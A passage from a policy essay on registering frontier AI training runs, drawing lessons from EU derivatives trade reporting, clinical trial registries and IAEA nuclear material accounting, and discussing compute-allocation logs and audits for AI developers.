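| Outdated valuation | 25% | Below 5% |
| Missing or abnormal end date | About 11% | About 2% |
| Wrong entity responsible for reporting | 1.6% | About 0.6% (January 2026) |

The 9% comes from Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From ESMA's 2025 Report On Quality And Use Of Data*. Missing valuations rose above 25% in the second quarter of 2025, then fell, but ended the period no lower than they began. Valuations update the recorded worth of existing contracts, so the gaps suggest that firms can register a contract properly and then neglect to keep the entry current. Developers might likewise register a long training run and then neglect to report changes to it.

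The fall in unpaired reports is an improvement, although it isn't directly comparable with the 3% from 2014, which covered only the worst types of derivative. About 35 million contracts are open on an average day, so 10–12% is still around four million records without a partner. A-Team Insight reports that repositories were rejecting only 1% to 2.5% of submissions by the end of the first year under the new formats. Most of the unpaired reports had therefore passed the automatic format checks.

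Fixing these errors takes people as well as software. In its latest round of checks, ESMA had 18 national authorities contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had at least halved for 149 of those problems. When two reports disagree, the authorities often can't tell which party made the mistake, so they have to ask both. Penalties were rare, with one fine of €90,000 in the whole EU in 2024.

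### How useful are the data?

The reports have helped in several emergencies. National authorities checked them almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022–2023, and used them in 2023 to look for exposure to troubled American regional banks. Nobody could get this kind of information quickly in 2008. But ESMA notes that poor data quality remains "a significant impediment" to the European Central Bank's work on financial stability.

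American regulators have had similar trouble. A-Team Insight's *Swap Data Was Supposed to Deliver Transparency* describes how Congress divided oversight of derivatives between two agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Reporting to the CFTC began in late 2012, but the SEC's rules took effect only in November 2021. More than a decade after the first reports, the agencies have signed an agreement that allows them to share the data. If one agency registered training runs and another kept the chip records, they would need such an agreement from the start.

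### One report or two?

In the US only one party, usually the dealer, reports a trade. This is cheaper and avoids conflicting reports, but it's hard to say whether American data are more accurate than EU data, because there is no second report to expose errors. The EU can measure the rate of unpaired reports only because it has both parties report.

Scott O'Malia, head of the derivatives trade association ISDA, supports dropping the EU's two-sided reporting to align with countries where only one party reports (Shashoua, *UTI*, 2025). In its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), ESMA estimates that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on three overlapping EU reporting regimes. It lists two-sided reporting among the three largest causes of this cost, mainly because firms have to investigate and correct mismatches.

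In July 2026, ESMA nevertheless decided against a full move to one-sided reporting, because authorities would lose the independent data they use to check whether reports are consistent and complete. It proposed that a financial firm should report for both sides whenever it trades with a non-financial company. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of those with a duty to report but account for less than 10% of reported trades, so this would relieve many companies with only a modest loss of information. *Lifeline keeps Europe’s hopes afloat for single-sided reporting* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in September that the industry might still get the one-sided reporting it wants.

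ESMA's compromise would give up part of what ESMA wants to protect, because when a bank fills in both halves of a report, the two halves will match even if they are false. The hypothetical developer's two compute estimates matched in the same way.

The EU's existing rule of two-sided reporting is the better model for AI. Its cost in derivatives comes from the number of reports. ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) counts 13.8 billion reported events under EMIR in 2025. Large training runs are so rare that officials could telephone both companies about every mismatch. If a registry received 100 pairs of reports a year and 12 of them failed to match, officials would have an average of one mismatch a month to investigate.

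A registry could also start with only a few matching rules, as the EU did with its new formats. Mondaq's *EMIR Reporting* explains that repositories began by comparing a limited set of fields in April 2024, and that more were due to follow two years later.

### Who should issue the run code?

The developer could create the code as soon as it plans a run, by combining its own LEI with a number it hadn't used before, without waiting for an official. But a compute provider couldn't tell whether the developer had reported a code to the authority, since the developer could make one up on the day the job started. A developer might also give the same run one code in Europe and another in America.

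The compute provider has a claim to issue the code under CPMI-IOSCO's "first touch" principle, by which the task goes to the first organisation that could reasonably do it. The provider knows about the rental contract early and has no reason to hide the size of the order, but it may not know whether the customer will use the chips for one run or ten. If a developer split one run among five providers, the run would have five codes, which is the problem that undermined the first EMIR reports.

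The remaining option is for a central authority to issue the codes. CPMI-IOSCO doubted that this could work for derivatives because there were so many transactions. EU repositories receive about 53 million new or updated records a day. Even if developers started 2,000 large training runs a year, the authority would issue only five or six codes a day.

An authority-issued code has practical advantages too. A provider could look it up before starting a very large job. The authority would record, by its own clock, when the developer first declared the run. The code would begin with the authority's LEI, so someone who saw it on an invoice or in a log couldn't tell from the code which developer was training a model. CPMI-IOSCO warns that publishing UTIs can reveal who one of the parties is, because the code may contain that party's LEI.

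The authority would have to issue the code automatically, as soon as the developer filled in the required fields. China's internet regulator can take 30 working days to issue a filing number. With a delay like that, developers would press for permission to train first and register later. An automatic code would also be harder to present as official approval, since everyone would know it had been issued without anyone reviewing the plan.

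If several countries wanted to number the same training run, they could follow the existing derivatives rules. The country with the earliest reporting deadline would issue the code, and the others would accept it. If that country's system broke down, the developer could use its own LEI to create a temporary code, which the authority could later link to the permanent one.

### A specimen record

The table shows how the invented run and the affiliate's further training might look in such a registry. In this example, the developer first expected to train for 55 days and later extended this to 62.5, so that the table includes a change of plan. The affiliate is a subsidiary that does a quarter as much training as the developer did. All codes and dates are invented, and the run codes contain spaces only for readability.

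| Field | Original run | Affiliate's further training | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code | 999900AUTHORITY00166 RUN0000017 23 | 999900AUTHORITY00166 RUN0000052 15 | Authority |
| Code issued | 2026-12-07T10:05:00Z | 2027-03-15T09:30:00Z | Authority |
| Developer's LEI | 999900DEVELOPER00190 | 999900AFFILIATE00160 | Developer and provider |
| Ultimate parent's LEI | None | 999900DEVELOPER00190 | LEI database |
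| Provider's LEI | 999900PROVIDER000185 | 999900PROVIDER000185 | Developer and provider |
| Type of run | Pre-training | Further training | Developer |
| Parent run | None | 999900AUTHORITY00166 RUN0000017 23 | Developer |
| Site | Provider's site 02 | Provider's site 05 | Developer and provider |
| Chips | 20,000 | 10,000 | Developer and provider |
| Planned start | 2027-01-08T06:00:00Z | 2027-04-05T06:00:00Z | Developer |
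| Planned compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Developer |
| Actual start | 2027-01-11T06:00:00Z | 2027-04-05T06:00:00Z | Developer and provider |
| Later changes | 2027-02-15: extended from 55 to 62.5 days; planned compute now 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | Developer |
| End | 2027-03-14T18:00:00Z | 2027-05-06T12:00:00Z | Developer and provider |
| Final compute | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Developer |
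| Chip-hours billed | 30 million | 7.5 million | Provider |
| Final weights | Hash of the model file | Hash of the model file | Developer |

In the second column, the developer is the affiliate, because it is the company doing the training.

The last two digits of each run code are check digits, calculated the same way as an LEI's. CPMI-IOSCO left check digits out of the UTI, which makes sense for codes that pass between computers. But people might type a run code into a rental contract, so the two extra characters seem worthwhile.

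When the provider's report arrives, the registry first looks for a developer's report with the same run code. If there isn't one, the provider may have mistyped the code, or the developer may have failed to report the run by mistake or hidden it deliberately. Mistakes will probably be the usual explanation, given EMIR's millions of unpaired records, but there are few enough runs for the authority to check every case.

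If both reports exist, the registry compares the fields that both companies supplied. The chip numbers should agree exactly, but the start times might reasonably differ by an hour or two if the provider counts from when it hands over the machines. The registry then compares compute with chip-hours. This gives 40% utilisation for both runs in the table, which is normal.

The original plan stays in the record after the developer changes it. An official can see that the run grew by about 14% and that the developer reported this on 15 February, three weeks before the original 55 days ended.

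The "parent run" field lets the authority add the two compute figures, which gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the affiliate's model. The affiliate doesn't have to know or report how much compute the original run used. But this only works if the parent run has a code. If the affiliate had started from a model too small to register, it could enter the hash of that model's weights instead, and the authority would have to ask or estimate how much compute was used to train it.

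### What doesn't carry over

Whatever one party to a derivative gains, the other loses, so each has a strong reason to keep an accurate record and to object if the other's is wrong.

A developer and its provider have opposing interests only over the bill. The provider wants payment for every chip-hour, and the developer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't receive, so chip-hours are the most trustworthy figure in the specimen record. The provider has no such reason to care whether the developer reports the right parent run or type of training, and it may not want to embarrass a large customer. An authority should therefore give more weight to agreement on chip-hours than to agreement on other fields.

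A trade also has a clear moment of agreement, which both parties can record to the second. A training run has no such moment, so the specimen record has separate fields for the planned and actual start. Two honest companies could still enter different times for the actual start unless the registry defined that term.

The largest difference is that an AI registry can't exempt training runs that developers do in their own data centres, because these can produce models just as powerful as runs on rented chips. EMIR excludes trades inside a single legal entity and exempts some trades between companies in the same group, which is reasonable for derivatives because these trades create no debt to an outsider.

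If the company split into a training subsidiary and a data-centre subsidiary, there would be two LEIs and two reports. But employees of the same company would write both reports, so the two could match in every field and still be false. The company could have written every entry itself except the time at which the authority issued the code.

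## Clinical trial numbers issued before a trial starts

A company's entry about itself is more useful if someone else has recorded when the company wrote it. For two decades, medical researchers have registered clinical trials, which are experiments that test treatments on volunteers. Whoever runs a trial describes the plan in a public registry and receives a number for it, ideally before the first volunteer joins. The registry records the date but doesn't approve the plan.

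### Why the plan needs a date

Drug companies have hidden results that could hurt sales. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 for suppressing trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

Unpublished trials distort the evidence even if every published one is honest. Suppose 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, and each has the usual 5% chance of finding a benefit by accident. On average, one team will find a benefit. If only that team publishes, the only trial doctors see will favour the drug.

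The same thing can happen inside one trial. If a team measures ten unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, the chance that at least one of them looks like a benefit is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The team could then write its article as if it had meant to study that outcome all along. A registry entry makes this harder because it fixes the primary outcome (the main result the trial is meant to measure) in advance, along with the treatments and the planned number of participants. These are among the 20 items on the World Health Organization's standard list. A vague entry would fix very little, so the medical journals that require registration also reject entries with missing fields or "uninformative terminology", according to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*.

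### The editors' rule and the law

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the team had registered the trial by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) repeated the condition shortly before it took effect.

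The editors had no legal powers, but they controlled publication in leading journals, which researchers badly wanted. They acted together, so a team couldn't take an unregistered trial from one leading journal to the next. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that companies and researchers resisted at first, fearing extra work and harm to competition, but that the response was later "overwhelming".

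Some of that response was a rush to meet the deadline. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, which covers the first five years of a Japanese registry, found a peak in registrations around September 2005 and cites a similar one at ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. In Japan, registrations then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years. The peak presumably included many older trials being registered late, so it overstates the lasting effect. From April 2007, applicants for certain Japanese government grants also had to register their trials, but the low numbers continued for another year.

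The FDA Amendments Act, a US law passed in 2007, relies on deadlines and fines instead. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) explains that the law covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, except the earliest stage of drug testing and small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or hospital responsible for the trial, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and submit results within a year of taking the last measurement for the primary outcome. The detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017.

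The law is looser than the editors' rule about timing, since a team can watch its first patients for three weeks before it commits to a plan. It also covers fewer trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024 and that the law did not cover most of them. Many teams must therefore have had other reasons to register.

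### Registered on time, reported late

Because the registry is public, outsiders can check who meets the deadlines. For *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole database every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified the trials whose results were due. DeVito and Goldacre repeated the exercise in January 2021 for *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*. An older study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm to find trials that the law probably covered.

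| Trials | Number | Results within a year | Results by the date of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended between January 2008 and August 2012 | 13,327 | 13.4% | – |
| Results due by September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Results due by January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |

The share on time was still only 37.5% in 2022. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be covered had no results, close to the 31% in the last row.

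Sponsors complied much better with the registration deadline. DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors registered 88.4% of 27,645 covered trials within the required 21 days. The median delay for late registrations was 111 days.

The gap between 88% and 40% suggests that a benefit researchers want, such as publication, is more effective than a fine they don't expect to pay. Part of the gap may also come from the tasks themselves, since registering a trial means filling in a form, while preparing the results takes far more work and the sponsor may not like them. The 88.4% also leaves out every trial that nobody registered, because those trials aren't in the database. Figures from an AI registry would leave out undeclared runs for the same reason.

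*Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* followed 2,892 German trials and found that 41% had reported results within two years, in a registry or an article. Most of these teams published an article, which helps researchers' careers, and fewer than 10% of the trials had results in a registry.

Some trials also get published without meeting the journals' condition of advance registration. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. The teams registered 698 of the trials before starting them, but published articles on 750. At least 52 trials were therefore published without advance registration, perhaps because many journals don't belong to the editors' committee.

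### The record of fines

A sponsor that breaks the US law can face a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for results that are a year late. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance. After that the sponsor has 30 days to correct the problem before the agency can fine it.

FDA rarely goes beyond a preliminary notice. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026. In July 2026, the enforcement table on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices and no fines. The table gives the trial number next to each notice, so a reader can find the registry entry. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex.

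The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, republished from Undark, cites an estimate that the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in fines. Campaigners petitioned the FDA to start imposing them, but it refused, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. It did agree to publish the preliminary notices.

Part of the problem is that it is hard to tell whom the law covers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) explains that officials must review each trial's files to decide. The campaign group compares the agency's 29.6% with an independent estimate of 21.5%. An AI law should let a computer decide from the registry entry alone whether a report is due, for example by comparing the planned compute with a threshold.

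In March 2026 the FDA sent messages about more than 3,000 trials with missing results. TranspariMED's founder expects hundreds of results to follow, because simple reminders have worked in Europe. DeVito welcomed the messages but worried that they would be a one-off.

Frontier AI developers might comply better than the average trial sponsor because they are large. In DeVito and Goldacre's data, sponsors with 11 or fewer registered trials reported 19.4% of results on time. The biggest sponsors reported 66.5% on time, which still means they missed the deadline for a third of their trials. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh, writing as head of the agency's drug centre, attributes industry's better record to departments that handle these duties.

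### Keeping the old versions

ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated earlier versions of each entry. Suppose a team registers a heart drug trial with deaths within a year as its primary outcome. A month after collecting the last data, it changes the primary outcome to hospital visits. There may be a good reason, such as too few deaths for a useful comparison. But the dates show that the team could have looked at the data before changing the plan, so a reader knows to ask about the deaths. The change would raise little suspicion if the team had made it before enrolling anyone.

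This works even though the registry never judged whether either outcome was a sensible choice. But the first version has to be registered early. A quarter of the late registrations in DeVito and Goldacre's data came at least 354 days after the deadline, when a team might have had a fair idea of its results. Somebody also has to compare the versions. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting randomised trials, tells authors to give the registry, number and registration date in the article, which at least makes the comparison easy.

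### A plan for a training run

An AI developer could register a plan in the same way. The sample run record in the discussion of derivatives has fields for planned and final compute. The table uses the same invented run and dates, and adds a purpose and a list of safety tests.

| | Plan, 7 December 2026 | Change, 15 February 2027 | Report after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
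| Purpose | General-purpose model for business customers | None | Business customers are using it |
| Safety tests | Cyber-attacks, biological weapons, copying itself to other machines | Biological weapons test removed | Results for cyber-attacks and copying itself |

The first two columns let an official see that the developer dropped a test five weeks into training. Without them, the final report would look complete. The official can then ask why the developer dropped the test. It may have turned out to be badly designed, or an early version of the model may have done alarmingly well on it.

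The plan should also state what test result would make the developer add safeguards or stop. Otherwise the developer could report every test honestly and still decide afterwards that a worrying score was acceptable.

Test plans go out of date faster in AI than in medicine. A model may show an ability that nobody thought to test for, or a better test may appear during the run. Developers should therefore be free to add and replace tests, as long as the old list stays in the record. In the purpose field, a developer could enter "general-purpose model", which is the kind of uninformative entry that the journals reject. It would be more useful to ask whether the developer intends to release the model, and whether it will use the model for its own AI research.

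The developer must also submit the plan before the first training job. The EU's rules allow a developer to give notice after training has begun, when it may already have early results.

The trial data suggest that developers would register training runs more reliably than they would report on them afterward. The registry could automatically withhold the next run number until the developer files any overdue report. A company that trains new models every few months would notice quickly, but withholding the number would only matter if the company needed it for something.

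### Replacing the journals

Scientific journals have little power over AI companies, which can announce a model on their own websites, so someone else would have to ask for the registration number.

| Who asks | When | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Market regulator | Before release | Most models that stay inside the company |
| Cloud provider | Before training | Runs in the developer's own data centres |
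| Insurer | When the developer buys or renews cover | Developers that carry their own risk |
| Government buyer | Before signing a contract | Models that no government buys |

Market access is the closest equivalent to publication. A regulator could refuse any large model whose run number is dated after training began. It would then have to decide, as journal editors do, how to treat valuable work that was registered late. A permanent ban would be harsh for a paperwork mistake and would tempt developers to hide it. The regulator would do better to accept the late registration, mark it as late and have an inspector examine the training logs.

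Cloud contracts have better timing because the provider can refuse to start an unregistered job. But a provider that did this alone would lose customers to competitors. The 11 journals avoided a similar problem by announcing their rule simultaneously. The large cloud companies would need a similar agreement or a law.

Insurers might ask for a registered plan if it helped them establish, after an accident, what the developer had intended and tested. It's unclear how much this would matter to the richest developers, which may be able to cover their own losses.

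Public procurement is the easiest place to start, since a government can write the condition into its next tender. This may not achieve much alone, because a developer that earns most of its revenue from private customers could ignore the condition. Japan's grant condition was a similar use of public money, and registrations there stayed low for a year afterwards.

### What to publish and what to seal

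Outsiders can see how badly trial sponsors report results because registry entries are public. The Bennett Institute's tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by sponsor because, according to the site, the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. Outsiders couldn't track compliance this way if all of an AI registry's entries were secret.

But a public plan would give competitors the same clues that a developer's cloud bills would. A registry could publish only the run number, the registration date and the report's due date, and seal the rest. Outsiders could then count overdue reports without knowing whose they were. If a report was late, the registry could also publish the developer's name, a penalty that would be inexpensive to impose and wouldn't require a court.

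A developer can also prove later what a sealed plan contained:

1. It writes the plan in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the file's hash, and the registry publishes the hash with the date.
3. When the seal ends, the developer releases the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can hash the file and check that the result matches.

Without the random string, a competitor could write out thousands of likely plans, with different compute figures, and hash each one until it found a match.

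A dishonest developer might seal several plans and later open whichever one fitted the results. The registry should therefore accept only one original plan for each run number, and each amendment should have its own dated hash. The developer might also claim to have lost the file. An authority could prevent that by keeping a readable copy, but thieves could then steal every developer's plans from one place. Alternatively, the developer could keep the file and face a heavy fine if it can't produce one that matches the hash.

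The seal on a plan should end automatically, perhaps when the developer releases the model or a year after training, whichever comes first. US trial sponsors can apply to delay reporting their results, but must do so before the results are due. DeVito and Goldacre found that only 66% of 1,354 requests met that deadline. If plans stayed sealed until someone acted to release them, many would probably stay secret for a long time. The authority could still withhold details that could help an attacker, such as how to trigger a dangerous ability.

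### Runs that nobody means to release

The editors' rule can expose bad results because a sponsor must register a trial before it knows how the trial will turn out. A company therefore has to register every trial whose results it may want to publish, including those that end badly.

An AI developer that hadn't decided whether to release a model would be in the same position. It would register the training run so that it could release the model later, and the entry would remain if the model turned out to be too dangerous to sell. A check at release would therefore lead developers to register some runs whose models are never released.

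It doesn't reach a model the developer always intended to keep for itself, just as journals have no leverage over a company that never wants to publish.

A regulator could extend the check to a released model's ancestors. If an internal model produced training data for a commercial one, the developer would have to show that the internal model's training run also received a number before it started. That would give developers a reason to register internal models that might later help train a product. The check still wouldn't cover a model that only writes code or runs experiments for the company's staff, because no released model would have to name it as a parent.

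For those models, the number would have to be required before the run could start, and no cloud provider can impose that requirement on a developer that owns its chips.

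## Accounting for all compute, as nuclear inspectors account for material

An authority could require a developer that owns its chips to account for all the time they were available, including time not spent on training. Nuclear inspectors have checked countries' uranium and plutonium in much the same way since the 1970s.

### The material balance

Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and have accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country divides its nuclear plants into accounting areas and reports the numbered batches of material that enter and leave each one. A batch, such as the powder in a container, is material that a plant handles as a unit and describes with one set of measurements. When one plant ships a batch to another, the IAEA can compare the sender's figures with the receiver's.

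About once a year, the plant's staff measure everything in the area, and inspectors check a sample of the measurements. They can then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 519 kg, 1 kg is missing.

The result is almost never zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks inside pipes. Inspectors therefore compare it with the error they would expect from honest measurement. If that error is typically 2 kg, a missing kilogram means little, but a loss of 8 kg would be very hard to explain as measurement error. The IAEA thinks a country would need roughly 8 kg to make a bomb.

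Material accounting works less well in big plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

A discrepancy can reveal a serious problem even when nothing has been stolen. In 2005, a gap in the accounts at Sellafield in Britain led staff to a broken pipe, which had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed room. The plant's operators had missed the leak for months.

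### Correct but incomplete

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found no significant discrepancy. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. In August 1991, the Security Council condemned Iraq and demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes.

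The IAEA now distinguishes between whether a country's declaration is correct, meaning that what it contains is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. A material balance is a good test of correctness, but it can't reveal a plant that the country never mentioned. Similarly, under-reporting makes an entry in an AI registry incorrect, and an undeclared run makes the registry incomplete.

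The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997, was designed to help with completeness. A country that adopts it must also declare:

- its uranium mines
- nuclear fuel research, even if the research uses no nuclear material
- every building on a nuclear site and what the building is for
- the manufacture and export of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts

Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and have a laboratory test the cloths for traces of uranium or plutonium. Much of this information belongs to private companies, so governments may need new laws to collect it. The UK passed its Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2000 for this purpose.

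For AI, the equivalent declarations would cover chip purchases, large electricity contracts and every building on a data-centre campus. An inspector examining one hall could then ask to see the hall next door. If inspectors lacked that right, a company could account fully for 20,000 chips while leaving a second cluster undeclared.

### When to declare a new facility

Countries used to have to give the IAEA the design of a new plant at least 180 days before it was due to receive nuclear material, when construction could be almost complete. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began asking countries to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, a rule known as modified Code 3.1.

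Iran accepted the 1992 rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a country can't change the arrangement on its own. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran considered this early enough because the plant wasn't going to receive nuclear material for more than 180 days, but the IAEA considered it years late. Iran applied the 1992 rule again from 2016, under its nuclear agreement with world powers, and stopped in 2021.

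The American proposal of 2024 resembled the older nuclear rule. It would have required companies to report clusters they planned to acquire or build within six months. If a data centre takes 18 months to build, the authority would get six months' warning, rather than the 18 it would get if companies had to report when they decided to build.

The decision to build a data centre is also easier to date than the moment when a developer "knows" how large a training run will be, because the company signs contracts for land, power and equipment. But the dispute over Fordow suggests that the law should state clearly which event triggers the duty to report, and bar companies from switching to a later one.

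### A balance of chip-hours

Suppose the developer of the invented run owns its 20,000 chips. Over a 90-day quarter, they offer

20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours

The developer then declares how it used them.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share of capacity | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 43.2 million | 100% | A count of the chips, perhaps from a chip registry |
| The invented training run | 30 million | 69.4% | The run's registry entry and the job logs |
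| Serving users | 8 million | 18.5% | Customer bills and network traffic |
| Idle | 3 million | 6.9% | Electricity records |
| Unexplained | 2.2 million | 5.1% | – |

At the invented run's speed, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The unexplained time could therefore hold

2.2 million × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's threshold. It's also an upper estimate, because one large pre-training run would be hard to do in scattered hours. If the hours were consecutive, they would add up to four and a half days of using the whole cluster.

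The same percentage is much more worrying in a larger fleet.

| Chips in the fleet | Unexplained at 5.1% | Compute it could hold | Share of the quarter needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.2 million chip-hours | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 16% |
| 200,000 | 22 million chip-hours | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 110 million chip-hours | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.3% |

A developer with 200,000 chips could fit a run three times the size of the EU's threshold into the gap, and one with a million chips could also pass the threshold used in California and New York. An authority should therefore set its alarm at a fixed amount of compute rather than a percentage, as the IAEA does with 8 kg of plutonium. For the EU's threshold and chips of this speed, that amount would be about 6.9 million chip-hours.

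The authority should also add up the gaps across quarters. If the smaller fleet had the same gap every quarter, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP during the fourth quarter. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the gap negative, as when a company counts a job twice, so a gap that is always positive suggests either a fault in the logging or something hidden.

But the greater risk may be that the developer mislabelled some of the hours it declared, which would not change the sums in the balance. If the cluster spent half of its "serving" time and all of its "idle" time on training, this would add 7 million chip-hours to the unexplained 2.2 million. The total of 9.2 million could provide 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

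Quarterly reports could also reveal missing chip-hours too late. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. The invented cluster can complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 15 days, so a balance calculated every 90 days could reveal the run more than two months after it ended.

### Logging every job

Companies already divide up their compute to some extent for their financial accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the total. These figures are in dollars rather than chip-hours, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. An inspector would need to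 see the jobs behind the totals, though an investor probably wouldn't.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose records of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to slow the development of more capable AI by moving compute to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. To show it had done this, a company would log every workload on all the compute it uses. Each entry would give the chip-hours, chip type and time window, along with details that depend on the type of work.

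| Type of work | Who started it | What it used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's key or login | Model and tokens | Whether the results feed into training |
| Internal use of models | An internal key | Model and tokens | AI research jobs launched from it |
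| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model and tokens | The workloads it monitors |

For the last three types, the log would also keep the model's input and output text, except where the company has agreed with a customer not to store it.

The company would next convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into "capabilities" (anything that helps make AI more capable) and everything else, and estimate how long chips were idle. In the proposal's example, 66% of compute goes to capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also feeds back into training.

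Finally, the company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. The disclosure would include the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category. Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability for false statements.

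To be useful for tracing, the log would also need to record the code of the training run each job belongs to. An authority could then add up every job under a code and compare the total with the registry. It could also spot jobs that changed a model's weights but had no code, as long as the log was kept honestly.

Tracing also needs an easier classification than Dean and Larsen's, because whether a job changed a model's weights is mostly a question of fact. By contrast, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary of capabilities work is too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than miss a harmful one. People would still argue about how to classify supporting work for tracing, such as the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning,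 so the rule should say that such work belongs to the run.

### Could the error be as low as 6%?

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their system couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to get around the limits. They mention deception by executives, conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, and more ordinary self-serving behaviour, in which staff skew their classifications without lying. They worry most about compute outside the company's own records and misclassified research. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure.

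The 6% is an estimate for a system that companies have not yet set up, so it deserves less confidence than a measured error rate. In the copy of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The IAEA can estimate its errors because laboratories measure the same reference samples repeatedly, but nobody has a comparable history of compute audits.

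Part of the audit is easy to analyse. Suppose 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category is mislabelled, and an auditor examines 30 projects chosen at random in proportion to their compute. The chance of picking at least one mislabelled project is

1 − 0.90^30 ≈ 96%

If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45%. Six such samples in a quarter would raise it to about 97%, provided the auditor always recognised a mislabelled project. Random sampling is therefore a strong check on labels, but it cannot detect work that was never logged. Any overall error figure depends on an assumption about how much compute a company could hide from the auditor, which is the hardest part to test.

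Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the same division between correctness and completeness. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that there are no hidden uses beyond it. He thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs both checks, since a company could otherwise break the rules on compute that nobody monitors.

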